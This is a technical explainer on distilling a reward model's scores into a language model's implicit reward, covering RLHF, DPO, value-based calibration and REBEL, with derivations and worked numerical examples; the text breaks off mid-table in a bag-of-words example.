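# Distilling a reward model into a language model's implicit reward, and how the result depends on the teacher

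## Preference data, reward models and the implicit reward of a policy

Reward model distillation is a method for training a language model on preferences. A separate network, the reward model, scores responses to a prompt. Training then adjusts the language model until its implicit reward, a quantity computed from its own probabilities, reproduces those scores. The method takes nearly all of its mathematics from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

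A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

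### Demonstrations and comparisons

A model that has only been pretrained continues text as internet text would continue, which is a different task from answering a request well. To narrow the difference, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token, on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Further training starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which the trained policy's probabilities are compared.

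Further training needs judgments of quality, and these mostly come as comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people struggled to score responses consistently on an absolute scale. Numerical scores would carry more information, but experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. In a Reddit post from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips for a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions the date and the beach. Another adds that it is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. A labeler can choose the better summary without scoring either one out of ten.

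Labelers can also rank several responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy however they are collected, and these contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Because two careful people can disagree about a pair, it makes sense to treat the label as the outcome of a chance event. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their results, supposes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that

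$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 makes the contest even, a gap of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

A reward model is a network trained to supply these scores. Ouyang and colleagues started from the SFT model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and response. Writing $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, training minimizes the average of

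$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

A gap of 2 in favor of the winner costs 0.13 on this loss. The same gap in favor of the loser costs 2.13.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. If every response to a prompt gained ten points, the predicted preferences would not change, so comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling all the scores does change the predictions, because it doubles the gaps, and a 73% prediction becomes an 88% one.

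When the same team trained reward models on data from four fifths of its labelers, the models predicted those labelers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the other labelers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy. The labelers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so a good part of the models' error probably reflects disagreement between people.

### Maximizing reward at a price

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that if a policy is trained only to maximize expected reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over the few that tie. This would be true even with a flawless reward, because the objective has no term that favors variety.

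Actual reward models are also far from flawless, and they are least reliable on text unlike their training data. The team behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* optimized a series of policies against one reward model with increasing force and had people judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this exploitation of errors as the reason for the standard remedy, which is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy:

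$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the KL penalty and lets the policy move further from the reference. In some tasks the penalty not only guards against errors but also preserves qualities that the reward doesn't measure. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a given style, they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

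This objective has an exact solution, and everything later depends on it. The derivation below follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Fix one prompt and put both terms under a single average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into the minimization of

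$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, with a constant $Z(x)$ that makes its probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting it into the line above gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

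Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

C has the highest reward, but at $\beta=1$ the optimal policy still produces B more often because the reference policy gives B three times the probability of C. Halving $\beta$ puts C well ahead. A response with zero probability under the reference policy would keep zero probability whatever its reward.

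Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The reward need not come from people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to training on automatically checkable answers, where only the source of the reward differs.

The optimal policy is hard to obtain directly from the formula. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to enumerate, and the network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution, whatever its parameters. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum iteratively. In each iteration, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy.

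### Reading the reward off the policy

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right needs only the probabilities of one response under two models, and both are easy to compute. It also makes sense for any policy at all, whether or not somebody trained that policy on a reward. This is the implicit reward:

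$$\hat r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward is positive for responses that the policy produces more often than the reference policy does and negative for those it produces less often. For the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ in the table, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is the original reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is 0.77 for that prompt.

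The leftover constant would be a nuisance if anyone needed it, since computing it means computing $Z(x)$. But it depends on the prompt alone, and two responses to the same prompt share it. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a prompt-dependent constant predict the same preferences under the Bradley-Terry model and lead to the same optimal policy. They also prove that each family of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. In principle, then, writing the reward as a log-ratio does not limit which Bradley-Terry preferences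 or optimal policies it can represent.

The way a reward is computed can still affect what a network learns in practice. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, using the same preference data and loss. The implicit models relied more on the specific tokens in a response. They tended to rank paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the explicit models did, but performed as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

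A response with a high implicit reward can still have a low probability. The reward measures a change relative to the reference policy, so a response can become a hundred times likelier and remain very rare. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs in which the better response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point of a graph once. The model's implicit reward was higher for the true cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct cycle when asked to generate one.

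### Fitting the gap to labels: DPO

Once the reward gap is available from the policy's own probabilities, the separate reward model becomes optional. One can put the implicit reward straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs, which is what Rafailov and colleagues proposed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

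This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, every log-ratio is zero and the predicted outcome of every pair is 50:50. Each update then raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\pi(x,y_l)-\hat r_\pi(x,y_w))$. The weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to about 0.05 once the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 3, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. In the original experiments, a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

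DPO needs no sampling during training. To test whether it still solves the same problem as RLHF, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs spanning several methods, DPO earned the most reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. The largest models had about 6 billion parameters, so the results are stronger evidence for the derivation than for which method is best at scale.

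Each preference label records which response was preferred but not by how much, and under some conditions this lets the fitted reward gap between the two responses grow without limit.

### Teacher and student

A reward model can supply the missing margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) keeps DPO's implicit reward but trains the policy so that the gap in implicit reward between two responses matches the gap between a reward model's scores for them, using a squared error instead of the win-or-lose loss. The reward model is the teacher and the policy is the student. DPO has no such teacher because its policy learns directly from the labels.

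The vocabulary comes from knowledge distillation, the older practice of training one network to reproduce another's outputs. With language models, distillation often means training a weaker model to predict, token by token, answers written by a stronger one. A reward model instead assigns a score to a response, which may come from the student, another model or a person. Bad responses are as useful for training as good ones, because a low score shows which way to move their probability. The teacher and student can differ in size, and Fisch and colleagues note that the teacher can score the whole training set once, in advance.

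The two kinds of distillation also produce different results when the student fits its teacher perfectly. A student that copies text ends up with its teacher's distribution over answers, regardless of where it started, whereas a student that matches a reward model's gaps for every possible response ends up at $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which depends on the reference policy as well as the teacher. If the three responses in the table keep the same rewards and $\beta=1$, but their reference probabilities are 0.66, 0.339 and 0.001, a student that reproduces every reward gap exactly still gives C, the response its teacher scores highest, less than 0.5% of the time.

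## Fitting the implicit reward to a reward model's scores

The distillation loss of Fisch and colleagues is the squared difference between the teacher's reward gap and the policy's implicit reward gap, averaged over pairs of responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim\rho}\left[\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

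Here $r$ is the teacher's score and $\rho$ is the distribution of training pairs. This distillation loss is least-squares regression with the teacher's score gap as the target, except that the prediction has an unusual form.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts with at least two responses each. Fisch and colleagues reuse the responses in the preference data that trained the teacher, but responses sampled from the SFT model would also do.
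2. Run the teacher on every response and store the scores. Training the policy does not change them, so the teacher can then leave memory for good.
3. Compute the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy is frozen, so its values can also be stored.
4. Subtract the implicit reward gap from the teacher's gap, square the result, average over a batch and update the policy by gradient descent. Then return to step 3 with the next batch.

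Suppose the teacher scores $y_1$ two points above $y_2$. At the start of training the policy's implicit gap is 0, so the error is 2. Gradient descent raises the log-probability of $y_1$ relative to that of $y_2$. The update is scaled by the error, so it shrinks as the gap approaches 2. If the gap overshoots to 2.5, the error becomes −0.5 and the update reverses direction. DPO's update on a labeled pair never reverses, because its loss always falls as the gap in favor of the preferred response grows.

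Scoring takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning. The teacher processes each finished response in one pass and can score all the responses in parallel, whereas reinforcement learning requires the policy to generate text one token at a time.

The pairs need no preference labels, because a label would only indicate which response is better, and the sign of the teacher's gap already indicates that. The order of the responses doesn't matter either, since swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ changes the sign of both gaps and leaves the squared error the same. The teacher learned from people's judgments, but nobody has to judge the pairs that train the student, so a developer can use as many unlabeled pairs as the budget allows.

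The teacher and student can differ in size and vocabulary because the loss uses only a single score per response from the teacher, not its internal layers or token probabilities. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-reading network with under half a billion parameters, to score responses for a 2.8-billion-parameter student. The teacher can also be much larger than the student, without increasing the compute needed to run the student after training.

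### An exact fit gives the optimal policy

Any policy that exactly minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This holds if the scores are finite and the assumptions of Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues are met: the reference policy gives every response some probability, the training pairs cover every possible pair of responses, and the minimization ranges over all possible policies.

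The proof is short. Fix a prompt. The optimal policy $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ has the implicit reward $r-\beta\log Z$, so its gaps equal the teacher's gaps and its loss is zero. A squared error cannot be negative, which makes zero the minimum, and any other minimizer $\pi$ must also have zero error on every pair. Rearranging that condition gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-r(x,y_1)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-r(x,y_2).$$

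The left side depends only on $y_1$ and the right side only on $y_2$, yet they are equal for every choice of the two. Both must therefore equal some constant $c$, and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{c/\beta}.$$

Probabilities sum to one, which forces $e^{c/\beta}=1/Z(x)$. So $\pi=\pi^*$.

The argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model or on the scores reflecting quality. A function that counted the words in a response would be distilled just as faithfully. Fisch and colleagues point out that if the score is 1 for the labeled winner of a pair and 0 for the loser, the loss becomes that of identity preference optimization (IPO), an existing variant of DPO that trains toward the same fixed gap on every pair.

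### Three responses worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and $\beta=1$. Each response's new probability is its reference probability times $e^{r}$, divided by the sum of these products, $Z=3.776$.

| Response | Reference probability | Teacher's score | Reference probability × $e^{r}$ | New probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
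| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The teacher's gap between A and B is $1-2=-1$. The policy's gap is $\log(0.360/0.5)-\log(0.587/0.3)$, or $-0.329-0.671=-1.000$, so the two match. The gap between B and C is 2 for both the teacher and the policy. Before training, the squared errors on the pairs AB, AC and BC were 1, 1 and 4, and all three are now zero.

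Expected reward rises from 1.10 to 1.53. A policy that always answered B would have an expected reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be $\log(1/0.3)=1.20$, leaving 0.80 after the penalty. The distilled policy's penalty is 0.21, which leaves 1.33, the highest reward after the penalty that any policy can reach.

A loses probability even though it scores higher than C. Under an exact fit, a response becomes more likely only if its score exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.33 here, and A's score is 1.

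### What each assumption is for

**The reference policy gives every response some probability.** If it gave B zero probability, the log-ratio for B would be undefined and B could not appear in a training pair. The optimal policy would never produce B either. If A and C split B's probability of 0.3 in proportion to their own, their reference probabilities become 0.71 and 0.29. The best policy at $\beta=1$ then has an average score of 0.87, and no value of $\beta$ can raise the average above 1, the score of A. Language models normally give every string of tokens some probability, so the assumption usually holds as stated, but a later section shows the problems that very small probabilities cause.

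**The pairs cover all responses.** Suppose the training data compared only A with C. Zero loss would then fix the ratio of their probabilities at $2.5e\approx 6.8$ but put no constraint on B. A policy that gives B 1% and one that gives it 99% would both fit perfectly, but the first would get an average reward of 0.88, less than the untrained model, and the second 1.99. The policy that training produced would depend on the starting point, the optimizer and how the network generalizes.

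The theorem's condition is stronger than necessary. If the data include the pairs A and B, and B and C, matching the reward gap in both pairs also matches the gap between A and C, because the gaps add. The data therefore only need a chain of pairs linking any two responses. Even that is unattainable for real text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token responses. Mao and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 responses per prompt, using a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens at each step. In practice, the policy's behavior on nearly all responses comes from generalization, about which the theorem gives no guarantee.

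The theorem assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only the distributions its parameters can produce. If none of these matches every gap, minimizing the loss means trading errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can give. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those its network can represent, weighting closeness by how many times each pair was compared. Datasets with identical, perfectly accurate preferences can therefore produce different policies if their comparison counts differ.

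Their example also has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has a single parameter $\theta$. It gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising A's probability therefore lowers B's, and no value of $\theta$ puts both A and B ahead of C. If comparisons of A with C dominate the data, DPO raises A's probability to match the reward gap between A and C. This makes B, the best response, less likely, and expected reward drops below its starting value. Poor coverage and small samples can't explain the failure, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third and the preference data are unlimited.

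Gopalan and colleagues prove this for DPO's logistic loss when $\beta$ is large, but the squared loss fails on the same example. At $\beta=1$, if $p_{AC}$, $p_{BC}$ and $p_{AB}$ are the shares of the three kinds of pair, the distillation loss is

$$p_{AC}(1-\theta)^2+p_{BC}(2+\theta)^2+p_{AB}(1+2\theta)^2,$$

and its minimum moves with the shares.

| How $\theta$ is chosen | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
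|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Distillation, 90% of pairs A–C, 5% each of the others | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Distillation, equal shares | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Direct maximization of reward minus KL | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The teacher is perfect in every row. The student still ends up worse than it started when the mix of pairs is lopsided, and a balanced mix leaves it short of the best policy it could represent. So for a restricted policy, minimizing the distillation loss is not the same as maximizing the RLHF objective.

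Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which repairs DPO by adding an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty confines the offsets to reward differences that would not change the best policy the network can represent near its starting point. In the example, the rewards 1, 2, 0 split into −0.5, 0.5, 0, which the policy can represent when $\beta$ is large, and 1.5, 1.5, 0, which the offsets absorb. The mix of pairs then no longer affects the result. After training on a general preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of the questions in the MMLU-Pro test correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, against 25.4% before training. The offsets may also absorb noise in the labels, so this large gain doesn't establish that misspecification limited DPO.

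Fisch and colleagues point out that models with billions of parameters have far more parameters than there are training pairs, which suggests that they could match almost any finite set of gaps. Gopalan and colleagues point out that there are far more possible responses than parameters. A large student can therefore probably reach a low loss on its training pairs even though no setting of its parameters would match the teacher everywhere. The mismatch then falls on responses outside the training data, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the policy class was rich enough.

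### Value-based calibration

At least three groups arrived at this regression in 2024, and Fisch and colleagues credit the other two. The version of Mao and colleagues, called value-based calibration, divides the teacher's gap by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ of its scores for that prompt:

$$\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\gamma\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\sigma(x)}\right)^2.$$

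Dividing the scores by their standard deviation was meant to stop prompts with widely spread scores from destabilizing training. In the first worked example, the standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.7, so the target for A against B changes from −1 to −1.43. If all the teacher's scores were multiplied by ten, the target would still be −1.43.

Multiplying the expression inside the brackets by $\sigma(x)$ shows that this is the distillation loss with a per-prompt $\beta=\gamma\,\sigma(x)$ and with each prompt's squared errors weighted by $1/\sigma(x)^2$. An exact fit gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\gamma\sigma)}/Z$, so the policy can move furthest on prompts where the teacher's scores barely differ between responses. That is reasonable if the small spread is an accident of the teacher's scale, but if the responses are about equally good, it magnifies differences that mean little.

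Mao and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05, so a response that scores one standard deviation above another has a target log-ratio gap of 20. That gap corresponds to a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, but over 100 tokens it comes to 0.2 per token, a factor of about 1.2. They also replaced the plain average over a prompt's pairs with a formula that gives more weight to the worst-fitting pairs, because many of the pairs are easy.

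The SFT model generated the responses, and the teacher scored them. As a control, DPO trained on the same responses using the teacher's ranking instead of its scores. With GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on assistant dialogues and 20.9 on Reddit summaries. Without further training, its summarization model also beat DPO's on news articles, winning 54.3% of comparisons and losing 37.8%.

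Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the teacher, which matched human preferences on 73.3% of summary pairs but only 67.8% of dialogue pairs. That is plausible, but the summaries were also much shorter, and each summarization prompt had twice as many responses. All the results come from one size of student, trained only on responses from the SFT model.

### Repeating the regression with the latest policy

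Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, were looking for a simpler replacement for PPO, which keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. Their algorithm does without the value network. In round $t$ it samples one response from the current policy $\pi_t$ and another from a base distribution $\mu$, which may be a fixed dataset or $\pi_t$ itself. It has the reward model score both, and then chooses the next policy to minimize

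$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\right)^2.$$

This is the distillation loss with $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$ and the latest policy as the reference. The new policy becomes the reference for the next round.

An exact fit gives $\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$, by the argument that proved Theorem 1. After $T$ exact rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{T\eta r}$, the same policy that a single regression against the original model would produce with $\beta=1/(T\eta)$. Each round therefore lets the policy move further from the starting model. In the first worked example with $\eta=1$, expected reward rises from 1.10 to 1.53, 1.80 and 1.92 over three rounds. B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.92 and would approach 1 with more rounds.

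Multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescaling is also a step of mirror descent, an older optimization method that can measure the length of a step by something other than how far the parameters move, as ordinary gradient methods do. When the measure is KL divergence, mirror descent's update for a probability distribution is exactly this one. Its guarantees therefore apply to REBEL when the regressions are perfect. Expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$.

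Large networks can't carry out the exact update. The natural policy gradient is a classical approximation that replaces the log-ratio by its tangent line at the current parameters and the KL divergence by a quadratic. The resulting step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,F^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[\nabla\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\big],$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes affects the policy's probabilities, and $F^{\dagger}$ is its pseudo-inverse. Gao and colleagues show that the same step solves REBEL's regression if one replaces the log-ratios by their tangent lines and solves the least-squares problem once, a procedure known as a Gauss-Newton step. The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, which rules it out for a model with billions of them. REBEL avoids it by running ordinary gradient descent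 on the squared error.

Gopalan and colleagues find that, when $\beta$ is large, the best policy a restricted network can represent lies one natural-gradient step from the reference policy, with $\eta=1/\beta$. A squared-loss regression on pairs sampled from the reference policy gives the same step. In the one-parameter example, this sampling produces the three kinds of pair equally often, and the regression gives $\theta=-0.5/\beta$, the correct answer for large $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ it stops halfway, as the table showed. Sampling from the current policy and taking small steps therefore protects against the reversal that a lopsided dataset causes, even when the network can't match every gap.

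Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does without an exact fit. Suppose that in every round the average squared error on the sampling distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then at least one of the policies from $T$ rounds falls short of any chosen comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ by no more than a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}}+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon},\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\circ(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

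The error $\varepsilon$ includes whatever the network can't represent, and more rounds won't remove that part. The coefficient $C$ grows as $\mu$ covers the comparison policy's answers less well. If the comparison policy always answers B and $\mu$ produces B 30% of the time, $C$ is 3.3. If $\mu$ produces B once in a thousand samples, $C$ is 1,000, and the same regression error allows a far larger shortfall. Theorem 1 guarantees the optimum under perfect conditions, and this bound shows how that guarantee weakens as the fit and the coverage get worse.

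In summarization experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 53.7% for DPO trained on a fixed preference dataset. A version of DPO that, like REBEL, sampled fresh responses each round but reduced the reward model's scores to win-or-lose labels reached 63.1%. This suggests that using the size of the gaps between scores raised REBEL's win rate by several points. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL reached 78.1% and the published result for PPO was 77.6%, a difference too small to rank them.

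More rounds of training sometimes lowered scores. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on an entire prompt set in each round, the score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard fell from 34.5 after the first round to 30.0 after the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, the second and third rounds added little. They suspect the model overfit to the training prompts.

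## Why use a reward model's scores instead of preference labels alone

DPO can train a policy on preference pairs without a teacher, so using a teacher has to justify the extra compute, which is moderate. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), training a 2-billion-parameter reward model on roughly 100,000 preference pairs took about 12 GPU-hours, and DPO took about twice that. A teacher might supply a finite reward gap for each pair, which a single label does not, and might rank unfamiliar responses more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does.

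### One label sets no limit on the gap

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. If $\Delta$ is the policy's implicit reward gap in favor of the first, the average DPO loss over the ten labels is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Suppose a pair of responses has ten labels, seven for one response and three for the other. The average loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.7$, which means a gap $\Delta$ of about 0.85 between their implicit rewards. The three dissenting labels keep the gap from growing further. With only one label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, which is 0.018 at a gap of 4 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows and has no minimum at any finite gap.

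Preference datasets usually contain only one or a few labels per pair. Fisch and colleagues work out the consequence for a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Training can then adjust each pair's implicit reward gap independently, and their Proposition 1 states that every global minimizer of the DPO loss makes all of these gaps infinite. A corollary states that such policies give the losing responses zero probability and each winning response a positive probability that can be arbitrarily small. The remaining probability can go to responses that never appeared in the data.

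Suppose a prompt has a winner W, a loser L and a third response N that nobody compared with anything. With $\beta=1$:

| Policy | W | L | N | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Mostly produces W | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.394 | 0.01 |
| Almost never produces W | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |

The last policy has by far the lowest loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between W and L.

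In real data, a labeler may rank several responses, so the middle ones win some pairs and lose others. A consistent ranking still doesn't limit the gaps between the responses' implicit rewards, because widening every gap lowers the loss on every pair. Only contradictions limit the gaps, such as repeated labels that disagree. Shared parameters can also create contradictions, because a change that lowers the loss on one pair may raise it on another, but a large policy can probably fit its training pairs anyway.

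### Why β does not prevent this

For the optimal RLHF policy, the log-ratio gap between two responses is their reward gap divided by $\beta$. DPO absorbs the KL penalty into the implicit reward, so its loss contains no separate KL term. If the labels imply an infinite reward gap, the log-ratio gap is also infinite, however large $\beta$ is.

The coefficient $\beta$ affects how fast the log-ratio gap $u$ grows under the loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$. If gradient descent acted directly on $u$ in small steps, $u$ would take about 80 times as long to reach 10 at $\beta=1$ as at $\beta=0.1$. In both cases it would eventually reach 10 and keep growing. A DPO policy that stays reasonable therefore does so because of early stopping, the limits of the network or some added penalty.

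### A vocabulary of three words

Fisch and colleagues also use a bag-of-words model, a language model that gives each word a fixed probability regardless of the words around it, to show how training can reach a degenerate policy. For example, the vocabulary could be "good", "bad" and "film", with a single preference pair in which "good film" beats "bad film".

Each word has one parameter, starting at zero. The winner contains one more "good" and one fewer "bad" than the loser, and both contain "film" once. Every DPO update therefore raises the parameter for "good", lowers the one for "bad" by the same amount, and doesn't change the one for "film". After the parameter for "good" has risen by $\tau$ and the one for "bad" has fallen by $\tau$, the probabilities are as follows, again with $\beta=1$.

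| $\tau$ | DPO loss | "good film" | "bad film" | "good good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
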